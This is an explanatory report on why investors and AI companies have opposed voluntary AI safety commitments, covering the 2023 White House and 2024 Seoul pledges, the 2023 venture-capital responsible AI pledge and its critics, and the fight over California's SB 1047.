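# Industry opposition to voluntary AI safety commitments and its effect on regulation

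## What voluntary AI safety commitments are and who has a stake in them

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or investor to take certain precautions with artificial intelligence. Breaking it carries no legal penalty, whereas a public authority or a court can enforce binding regulation. Most commitments concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier developers that build it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release and, in extreme cases, to hold back a model they cannot make safe.

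Some investors and executives have opposed even voluntary commitments. Their reasons are not obvious, because a company that dislikes an unenforceable promise can decline to sign it, or sign it and do little. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that a company can fulfill only part of a promise, or fulfill it in ways outsiders can't check. They scored companies on public evidence that they had kept their commitments, and the average score was 53%.

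A company that has no intention of joining a voluntary commitment may still have reason to oppose it, because such commitments can become binding. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Peter Wildeford describes a path that airlines took decades ago: a few companies adopt a safety practice on their own, governments and industry make it a shared goal, the practice proves workable and becomes normal, and lawmakers then write it into binding rules, sometimes with additions. Courts can hold companies to the practice even earlier. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do, so a plaintiff could cite the signers' practices against a company that never signed.

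Voluntary commitments can also make regulation less likely. When the first big set came out in 2023, the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that the commitments might guide future regulation "or perhaps forestall" it, since Congress would feel less urgency if companies were already behaving responsibly. Researchers use the term "crowding out" for cases where demand for a law weakens because a voluntary measure seems to have dealt with the problem. Whether someone opposes or welcomes a pledge depends a good deal on whether they expect it to lead to regulation or forestall it.

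### From open letter to law

Commitments vary in how much they ask of the people who sign them, and it helps to put them on a scale.

An open letter requires the least of its signers, who state a view or make a request, usually of somebody else. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote one to Congress in December 2026. The letter proposed a seven-point framework for AI legislation with a standalone regulator, but it did not oblige Gates to do anything.

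A company pledge goes further, because the company makes specific promises about its conduct. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve developers with such policies. The company typically names capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risks and need new safeguards. But the company can change its policy. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a promise to pause development from its policy and substituted nonbinding goals, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

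In a government-brokered accord, several companies make the same promises at once, with officials as hosts and witnesses. This adds publicity and lets officials question the companies later, but it does not necessarily add enforcement. President Trump called the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for upholding it. The White House has since set deadlines, but LaCasse reports that nobody knows what would happen if a company missed one.

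A code of practice is more closely tied to law because it spells out how a company can meet a duty that a statute already imposes, as the European Union's code for general-purpose AI does for parts of the EU AI Act. Signing is optional, but a company that refuses must still meet the duty and show by other means that it complies.

Law is at the far end, enforced through regulators, courts and penalties. In the United States, states can pass AI laws, but Congress can displace them with a national law on the same subject, which is called federal preemption. A company might therefore want a federal law mainly because it would remove state laws.

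Some documents, such as the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, are hard to classify. The Principles came out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland, and a private foundation drafted them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed them. LaCasse says it is unclear whether they are binding, and they probably fall between an open letter and an accord.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

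Two early accords set the pattern for most of what followed. On July 21, 2023 the Biden administration announced promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises:

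1. Have people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangers before release ("red-teaming"), including help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, from thieves and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
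5. Help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, through watermarks or records of origin.
6. Publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they covered no existing products. A company some way behind the leaders could have kept releasing models for years without those promises applying to any of them. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, as Wang and colleagues note.

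The companies also intended their promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues come into force". The administration's introduction called the promises "only a first step" toward binding obligations, but the companies did not promise to support the regulations that would replace their commitments. A signer could therefore lobby against such a law without breaking the agreement. Fortune (2023) observed at the time that the document also left open who would check on the companies, since some of the promises called for outside oversight without naming an auditor.

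The British and South Korean governments announced the second accord at an AI summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, with sixteen signers, this time from several continents. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

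Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The company would set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and say what it would do if a model reached or passed them. The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also contains a promise with no counterpart in the 2023 list, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

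Taken literally, that is a promise to give up a product, but the companies keep wide discretion over how to apply it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons. It can also withhold some commercially sensitive details from the public. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued soon afterwards that safety tests mean little unless a regulator can block a release, as drug regulators can (ITPro, *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*).

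### Who gains and who loses

A pledge usually demands little of a frontier developer and sometimes benefits it. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A public pledge is one way for a company to respond to that worry while staying in charge. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several ways of governing AI on six dimensions and rates the voluntary commitments as failing on four and the EU AI Act as failing on none. Under the voluntary commitments, the developers define safety, judge whether they have achieved it, and revise the terms when they like. This control is a large part of the appeal for a company deciding whether to sign, though a critic would call it the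 central weakness of pledges.

A pledge places a much heavier burden on a developer when it requires slowing down. Wildeford describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma: all the companies might be better off if all were careful, but any one of them can gain by cutting corners while the others hold back. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave roughly this reason for dropping the pause promise, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company has taken a similar position on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic will unilaterally accept embedded evaluators (outside safety assessors with ongoing, employee-like access) but wants the other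 steps to be industry-wide.

A law could solve that problem by binding the rivals too, which is why a developer may sincerely want one. It would also bring penalties and outside judges, and the company could not rewrite it on its own. But large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff that small ones cannot, so they might also want a strict law to protect their position. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or some firms in it, bends rules or regulators to serve itself instead of the public, and opponents of AI safety laws often raise this charge. The charge is hard to assess from motives alone, since a company that fears AI and a company that fears competition could ask for the same statute.

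Rivals that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a different worry, because once the weights are public they cannot recall the model, monitor its use or stop users from removing its safeguards. The third White House promise covered only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it required little of these companies. The Seoul promise is more demanding, because a threshold for intolerable risk could rule out open release for the strongest models. In March 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies that had accepted the Seoul commitments without yet publishing a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Most of them release open-weight models. This is consistent with the promise being awkward for open-weight developers, but the six are also smaller than the leading American developers,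 and Meta, then the best-known publisher of open weights, had produced its framework. Open-weight developers have most to fear from a law that makes the original developer responsible for whatever later users do. A law that exempts open models would give them an advantage.

Chip makers sell to all the competing AI developers, so they care less about which one leads than about how fast AI development proceeds. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. On September 14 Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3%, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) explains the split by who depends on AI spending and who could profit from cutting it. A Chinese-language Yicai report on the fall in chip stocks (Zheng, 2026) put Nvidia's loss of market value that day at about $177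 billion. One day's prices prove little, and Nvidia's shares had been falling since September 4, but the split is consistent with chip makers' interest in continued AI spending.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the choice between fast innovation and safety a false one, a week after predicting that cybersecurity would be AI's next big market. Both remarks fit Nvidia's interests. A pledge to test more, or to defend networks with AI, costs a chip maker almost nothing and may even increase its chip sales, and Nvidia signed both the 2023 and the 2026 White House commitments. A pledge to train fewer or smaller models would hurt Nvidia's business, and a law requiring this would hurt it more because customers could not back out.

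Venture investors hold stakes in many start-ups, most of which will never train a frontier model. A pledge by the investor can reach all of them at once, including companies with five employees and no safety staff. Even a pledge among the largest developers may spread, since Morrison Foerster expected the 2023 promises to "set the tone" for smaller companies that had no part in the talks. The investor bears that burden across the whole portfolio and risks losing founders to a competitor who asks for less. Investors might find a law easier to accept if its size threshold were high enough to spare the start-ups. But they cannot count on the threshold staying high, and some have paid to be heard on the question. The Straits Times reports that some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with President Trump, came from people who run or invest in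 AI companies.

Public shareholders have reasons both to support and to oppose safety commitments. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares on the stock market devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One risk is that the company's models could improve faster than its safeguards, leading to accidents and government intervention. But Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends on having the best models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, sees a tension between these statements that shareholder pressure could worsen.

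A voluntary safety commitment protects a company's shareholders if it prevents a disaster, but costs them money if it delays a product while rivals keep selling theirs. A law would spread the delay across the industry. It might also reduce the danger from other companies' mistakes, which Anthropic lists as a risk to its own business. How much a shareholder gains from that reduced danger depends on what else they own. An AI disaster would hurt someone with shares across the whole market whichever company caused it, so they have more reason to accept a general slowdown than someone who has invested only in one developer.

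### Three kinds of opposition

With interests this mixed, opposition takes several forms, and it is easy to confuse them.

The most obvious form of opposition is refusing to sign a pledge. An investor or company may refuse, and argue that others should too, because the text concedes a danger they do not believe in or because they expect it to become law. Others may have no objection to safety work but refuse because they think the particular document is bad.

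Other companies sign a pledge but oppose a law with similar content. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all signed the White House commitments, and had just signed the Seoul ones, when they argued against a California safety bill in 2024. There is a reasonable case for doing this, though it may sometimes be hypocrisy. Regulators find it hard to write good rules for a technology they do not yet understand, and Wildeford argues that a voluntary trial gives lawmakers evidence about what works. A company with this concern should be able to name a version of the law it would support. If it calls every version premature, it is probably using the pledge as a substitute for a law.

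The remaining form of opposition is to sign a pledge after it has been weakened. In September 2026 the public debate began with calls to slow frontier development. By the end of the month the companies had signed a White House accord centered on internal controls and outside audits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This kind of opposition is the hardest to trace because the final text usually doesn't record the signatories' objections. An outsider can compare the early demands with the signed text, but without the drafts it is difficult to tell who removed the rest.

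## The 2023 responsible AI pledge for venture investors

An early case of open opposition to voluntary AI commitments came from venture capital. On November 14, 2023, about 35 investment firms pledged to encourage responsible AI practices at the start-ups they fund. Several other investors publicly attacked the pledge, and some people in the AI field called off meetings with venture firms.

Hemant Taneja, head of the venture firm General Catalyst, and two former executives of the payments company Stripe founded Responsible Innovation Labs, the nonprofit that organized the pledge. The nonprofit's mid-2023 *Overview* of the project describes a working group that met weekly over the summer and included Meta's chief ethicist and a policy analyst from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the effort and were contributing to the draft. The US Commerce Department gave feedback about its own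 priorities.

The organizers argued for a separate pledge because of differences in staffing. Large companies employ specialists in responsible AI, some with doctorates in the subject, "and early-stage companies don't have that", the group's adviser Lauren Wagner said in *Commerce Department and VC firms partner to encourage “responsible” AI use for start-ups* (Confino, 2023). A person close to the project also told Confino that the group had deliberately chosen start-ups to keep AI rules from being written in favor of the biggest companies, though opponents soon accused the pledge of helping those companies.

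### What the signers promised

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo came to San Francisco for the launch and presented the pledge as an extension of the White House commitments of that July, which covered only large developers. PYMNTS (2023) lists the five commitments:

1. A broad promise to act responsibly with AI, with governance inside the company to support it.
2. Transparency and record-keeping, to an "appropriate" degree.
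3. Forecasts of the risks and benefits of the AI.
4. Audits and tests.
5. Regular improvement in response to feedback.

The commitments do not specify a test, a passing score or a level of risk at which a start-up should hold back a product. The signer decides how much transparency is "appropriate". A start-up could arguably meet the third commitment with a page of notes before each release. A longer protocol that came with the list offered only guidance on how to organize a responsible AI team, run safety tests and consult outsiders.

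The framework asked even less of the investors themselves. According to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*, they were to consider the commitments during due diligence, the checks made before investing, and encourage their companies to do the same. Venture firms rarely hold a controlling stake, so they can often do no more than encourage. The signers were left to enforce the pledge themselves. Gaurab Bansal, who ran Responsible Innovation Labs, told InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* that founders would watch whether investors kept their word, "and vice versa".

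Six weeks before the launch, Confino had described stricter terms, under which signers would disclose safety evaluations and submit to regular audits. That description probably overstated the terms, at least on disclosure, because the mid-2023 plan already had the heading "Appropriate Transparency." The drafters may instead have softened the text before the launch.

### "Absolutely not"

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, reposted the announcement on X with the words "Absolutely not", according to Government Technology's *Tech Leaders Release AI Safety Principles With Federal Backing*. He had set out his reasons at length a month earlier in the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay published on October 16. In it, he credits technology with creating growth and abundance and denounces attempts to regulate it, according to Axios' *Civilization depends on more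 AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023). Thubron (2023), in *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto*, counts social responsibility and risk management among the essay's targets.

TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reproduces the manifesto's central claim about AI, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Andreessen also likened deaths that AI could have prevented, had it existed, to murder. Someone who believes this might object even to a promise nobody can enforce, because a delay would be just as deadly whether a law or a voluntary promise caused it. The manifesto also attacks risk management by name, and forecasting risks and testing before release are ordinary parts of it.

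The claim has some merit for particular products. Nathan Labenz, an AI developer who discussed the pledge that month in *AI Discourse Deranged*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, agreed that slow adoption leads to deaths. His example was a study by the self-driving car company Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars led to no bodily injury claims, against 1.11 claims per million miles for human drivers. Yet Labenz thought the five commitments were common sense. His example also shows a gap in the manifesto's argument, because people can know that a product saves lives only if somebody has tested it and published the results. Andreessen counts the deaths caused by delay but not those that a faulty product could cause.

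Other critics soon joined in, and by November 15 Taneja was replying to them. Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and entrepreneur, wrote that he liked many of the signers but rejected their "philosophy of capitulation", and added: "We will fight government control over compute with everything we have." The pledge does not mention compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, so he was evidently objecting to what he expected to follow. The head of a cryptocurrency-related start-up thanked the organizers for a "very helpful list to not accept money from". People who canceled meetings with investors said that such statements endangered open-source AI research and contributed to regulatory capture.

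Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made a more technical objection to the fourth commitment, which was to audit and test "to ensure product safety". "It is literally impossible to *ensure* safety of a general purpose model", he wrote, and trying to do so would probably reduce safety. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which he had published a week earlier, argues that a developer cannot rule out every harmful use of a general-purpose model because it can do almost anything a user asks. It argues that rules requiring safe models, rather than safe uses, would therefore concentrate powerful AI in a few hands, which could be more dangerous than the original risk.

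Howard was right about the word "ensure", because testing can't provide that guarantee. The rest of his argument applies less well to the pledge, because the fourth commitment concerns products, and Taneja's examples were services in education and personal finance. In an April 2024 passage quoted by Willison (2024), Howard said governments should regulate high-risk applications of AI, such as those in healthcare. A start-up that tests its tutoring app is doing something close to what he recommended. His objection applies more strongly to the few signers, such as Inflection, that trained their own general-purpose models.

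PYMNTS also reports complaints that venture investors lack the skill to audit AI models, and that much of the pledge's text dealt with risks to the investors and their backers. *Responsible Innovation Lab*, in the newsletter Ben's Bites, criticized vague definitions and a lack of optimism about technology. Vagueness is a fair criticism, but a company can meet a vague promise with little effort, so this criticism is compatible with the claim that the pledge would burden start-ups only if somebody later fills in the details.

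Some of the hostility was aimed more at Taneja than at the pledge's text. Clark's profile of him in The Information describes "a loud chorus of jeers" from other investors at his view that profit must come with purpose. Erik Torenberg, Labenz's co-host, said critics found Taneja "too European" and did not want him speaking for the industry. Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* describes venture firms on both sides as having similar incentives and advertising their values partly to attract founders. Signing could appeal to founders who sell to hospitals or banks, and refusing could appeal to those who build open-source models.

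### How the signers answered

In his reply of November 15, Taneja stressed the value of open source and said that a company's internal governance was different from regulation. He opposed "bad/over regulation", citing some European proposals, and promised to help founders at every stage reach the government so that officials would not hear only from companies with large Washington offices. He conceded a good deal to the critics but left the five commitments unchanged.

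Other signers made a business case. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital told Axios that his firm wanted people to adopt the products it funded, and that they would do so only if they felt comfortable with them. Bansal argued that building in responsibility early was cheaper than adding it later. If they were right, many start-ups would have done most of this without a pledge. Labenz made a similar point about the fifth commitment, which he considered standard practice for any software company.

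### A step toward law

Torenberg summed up the critics' main worry as a "Trojan horse". He granted that the text was reasonable on its own, but warned that a soft standard would give some body the credibility, and later the legal power, to decide who may build AI. He cited social media companies, which in his view had apologized and cooperated for a decade and still lost control of the argument.

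The critics had good evidence that the voluntary commitments were intended to lead to regulation. A senior Commerce official told Axios before the launch that such commitments were "critical first steps that can serve as a bridge to regulation". In its mid-2023 plan, the group listed "effective, evidence-based regulation" among the things it wanted to make room for and promised recommendations for industry rules. In Venture Daily's *Top VC Firms Unite to Create Protocol for Thousands of AI Portfolio Companies*, Farshchi said he expected that "the output of the community will be regulation", while Ganesh Bell of Insight Partners, another signer, said, "This is not regulation." Bell was correct about the pledge itself, but his statement did not address the concern about what would follow it.

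Yet Axios also reported that the organizers hoped to head off top-down regulation. In his launch announcement, which Labenz read aloud on the podcast, Taneja noted that President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the month before, consisted largely of reporting requirements, and warned that it could develop into rules that slowed innovation. These aims are compatible. Investors who think some law is inevitable have reason to help shape a mild one, while those who think the industry can prevent any law have reason to concede nothing. The two camps disagreed more about how Washington would respond to the pledge than about its purpose.

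Labenz thought refusal would backfire. He said that surveys showed the public wanted government action on AI, and that an industry that attacked its own members for publishing good practices would invite the heavy-handed law it feared. Torenberg partly agreed. He thought self-regulation could help avoid clumsy rules, and suggested that the critics write their own standards.

The argument that this pledge would be a step toward law is weak. Biden had already issued his executive order on AI when the pledge launched, and European negotiators agreed on the EU AI Act a few weeks later, after talks that had begun long before. Neither the US nor the EU needed a list from venture investors. The five commitments are also so general that any legislator could have written them unaided, so blocking the pledge would have deprived future lawmakers of very little.

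The protocol could more plausibly gain legal force through the courts, since an injured customer's lawyer could present it as the expected standard of care, even against a start-up that had not signed. Labenz wondered whether this was partly why critics objected. Loudly disputing that the list represents the industry might weaken such a claim, so an investor would have a practical reason to object publicly instead of quietly declining. None of the critics gave this reason, so it remains Labenz's guess.

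### The cost to a small company

The charge of regulatory capture was several months old by then. In July 2023 Andreessen had called big companies that favored AI rules "bootleggers" (Confino, 2023), a term from the Prohibition era, when Baptists supported a ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from it. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told lawmakers that he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups, but "We still need them to comply with things". Fortune (2023) reported his remark alongside similar warnings about capture from another investor, Bill Gurley.

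The economic reasoning depends on fixed costs, which do not grow with the size of the company. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a compliance program needs one specialist and an outside audit, which together cost $200,000 a year, and that each employee also costs a company $200,000 a year.

| Illustrative figures | 10-person start-up | 10,000-person company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payroll | $2 million | $2 billion |
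| Compliance cost | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of payroll | 10% | 0.01% |
| Cost per employee | $20,000 | $20 |

As a share of payroll, the start-up's cost is a thousand times larger. A large company would usually have more to check, but even if it ran a separate $200,000 program for each of 100 products, it would spend $20 million, or 1% of payroll, still a tenth of the start-up's share. So the argument is sound for any rule that imposes the same minimum on every company.

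The pledge set no minimum. Labenz's own company, Waymark, helps customers write video scripts, and the worst output he could imagine was a hostile or racist script. He thought such a company should test its product but should not have to meet the standards of a frontier lab. If the start-up in the example spent two weeks of one employee's time on testing and documents, it would cost about $7,700, or 0.4% of payroll. A free protocol could lower that cost because each company would not have to invent its own procedure. Even the mandatory evaluations planned under Biden's order applied only to developers of the most powerful models.

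The critics have a better case if investors make the pledge a condition of funding. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised clients in February 2024 that investors who had signed would look for detailed testing protocols, evidence of governance and clear forecasts of risk, and expect companies to put more resources into explaining their products. A founder who needs the money might not feel that meeting these expectations is voluntary. But the founder could go to Andreessen Horowitz or another firm that had not signed, and competition for good start-ups limits how much paperwork any investor can demand.

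The start-up argument outlasted the dispute over the pledge. Andreessen Horowitz later built a policy program around protecting "little tech", which its head of AI policy presented on The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who also criticized the pledge, became a particularly forceful opponent of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, according to *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore* (Brice, 2024).

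### What became of the pledge

Despite the backlash, more than 100 venture funds and other technology organizations had signed the pledge by February 2024, Lowenstein Sandler reported. In March 2024, the investor Ron Conway and his firm SV Angel released an even looser open letter about building AI responsibly, which drew over 300 signers, including OpenAI and Google, according to TechTarget.

It is much harder to tell whether the signers changed their behavior. None of the five commitments requires them to publish what they did. Wang and colleagues could score the White House signers because some of their promises were specific enough to check, but an outsider would struggle to score "appropriate transparency". The organizers later focused on helping founders. In April 2024, Responsible Innovation Labs used its newsletter to offer start-ups a guide to handling elections, and the Startups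 & Society Initiative describes coaching, peer learning and a summit in September 2025.

Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre came closest to an outside check in December 2023, when they surveyed the ten largest venture funds investing in generative AI and the two most active start-up accelerators, which give very young companies training and a little money. Three of the 12 mentioned a public commitment to considering responsible technology in their investments. Only one made an explicit commitment to human rights, only one said it checked for human rights problems before investing, and only one supported its portfolio companies on responsible technology.

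General Catalyst and Insight Partners, both signers, were among the 12, as was Andreessen Horowitz. By Amnesty's measure, only one firm in the survey was supporting its companies on responsible technology, so at least one of the two signers was not providing the kind of support the pledge was about. However, the pledge was only weeks old, and Amnesty was applying the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, which are more demanding than the five commitments. The survey is better evidence of the industry's practices when the pledge began than of whether signers kept it.

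In a statement for a Senate forum on December 6, 2023, Teresa Carlson of General Catalyst cited the firm's signature on the pledge while asking the government to help companies of all sizes pay for computing power (*Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*, 2023). She said the firm did not make such requests "without offering our own commitments". That month Andreessen Horowitz, which opposed the pledge, announced that it would start donating to members of Congress who shared its view of technology. In September 2024 General Catalyst launched a policy institute, which its leaders introduced in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024).

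In May 2025, Marc Bhargava told a House subcommittee that General Catalyst routinely assessed ethical and operational risks before investing in AI companies, but he did not mention the pledge's commitments (*Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava, Managing Director, General Catalyst*, 2025). He recommended audits and red-teaming "as an industry best practice" and preferred a national framework to a patchwork of state policies. It is unclear whether any statute or agency rule borrowed from the pledge. This is difficult to determine because a law that required governance, documentation and testing could resemble all five commitments without being based on them.

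## California's attempt to turn safety promises into law, 2024–2025

California's Senate Bill 1047 was an open attempt to write voluntary commitments into law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) pointed out that the largest developers had already agreed to test their models. He wanted testing to be "a matter of law rather than merely voluntary commitments", because companies change leaders and face new competitive pressure. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill despite their earlier promises. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a milder law a year later.

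### What the bill would have added

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage, and disasters of similar severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

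| Duty | What developers had already promised | What SB 1047 required |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a framework with thresholds of the company's choosing | Publish a plan, follow it, and give the attorney general the unredacted version on request |
| Testing | Attack models to find dangers before release | Test for critical harm before release, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests |
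| Shutdown | No specific promise | Be able to halt training and shut down every copy the developer controls |
| Audits | Some outside testing, but no regular audit | Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted report |
| Liability | None | Face lawsuits from the attorney general, with penalties tied to the cost of training |

SB 1047's shutdown, audit and liability duties were new. Its rules on plans and tests would mainly have made companies' existing promises enforceable. The bill would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Seoul commitments came close to this, but under the bill a court would have decided what counted as unreasonable.

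A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's safety plan with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. One company's voluntary practice could therefore have raised the legal standard for its rivals.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The bill also gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, protected whistleblowers, required large computing providers to identify certain customers, and created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

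### The campaign against it

The state Senate approved an early version 32–1 in May 2024, and opposition became much louder over the summer. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. More than 130 founders signed a letter, circulated by the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warning that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

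The warning about jail referred to a draft clause requiring developers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest but wrong prediction would not qualify. In a 14-page reply from Andreessen Horowitz (2024), chief legal officer Jaikumar Ramaswamy argued that officers would be swearing to uncertain judgments about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the certificates less informative. That was a fair practical objection, but it doesn't support the claim about jail. Legislators removed the perjury clause in August.

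Ramaswamy also argued that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. He counted three existing models above a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and expected the number to at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune (further train) a model that the bill already covered, and the three models he counted were not made that way. Cheaper computing would not have brought in small companies either, because the $100 million cost test would have stayed in place. His stronger point was that some start-ups, including several that his firm had funded, had raised well over $100 million to train models. Wiener's statement that the bill did not apply to start-ups was therefore too strong.

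The largest companies also wrote letters. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Rob Sherman of Meta complained that the bill required compliance with nonexistent standards and put "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The National Venture Capital Association later asked Newsom to veto the bill (*Request for Veto*, 2024).

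OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of August 21 from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. He argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they were a matter of national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Kwon cited the White House commitments as a sign of federal progress, in effect using a pledge as an argument against a law. He also named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, none of which would have made it test a model or hold one back. By his description, they dealt with backing for a federal AI safety institute, access to research resources, and education.

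Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was nearly right, since Kwon objected more to state officials overseeing safety plans than to the plans themselves.

Some Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, which made it politically easier for Newsom to veto it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on August 7, and former Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other Californians in Congress came out against the bill later that month. In an August 19 letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the latest amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct".

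The Markup noted that the technology companies said little about the whistleblower protections in SB 1047. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left his job as a governance researcher at OpenAI earlier that year, considered these protections a main reason to support the bill. He said that in 2022 Microsoft deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in breach of internal safety procedures. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. This is one former employee's account, but it shows why supporters did not want to rely on companies to enforce their own promises.

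### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic took a position between the two camps. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill but promised support if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted every large developer to publish a safety plan, but each company would decide what its plan contained. Until a catastrophe happened, the state would mostly check that companies published their plans and told the truth about them. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

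The company's leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. The company argued that if developers did not yet know what worked, a new state agency might well require the wrong things. This proposal's weakness is that liability deters a company only up to what it can pay, and the damages from a mass-casualty attack could bankrupt even a large developer.

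Legislators adopted many of the changes. They dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. But they kept mandatory audits, identity checks on computing customers, and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. In a second letter, dated August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". It also thought companies like itself could probably manage the burden. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had spelled out a version of the bill that it would accept.

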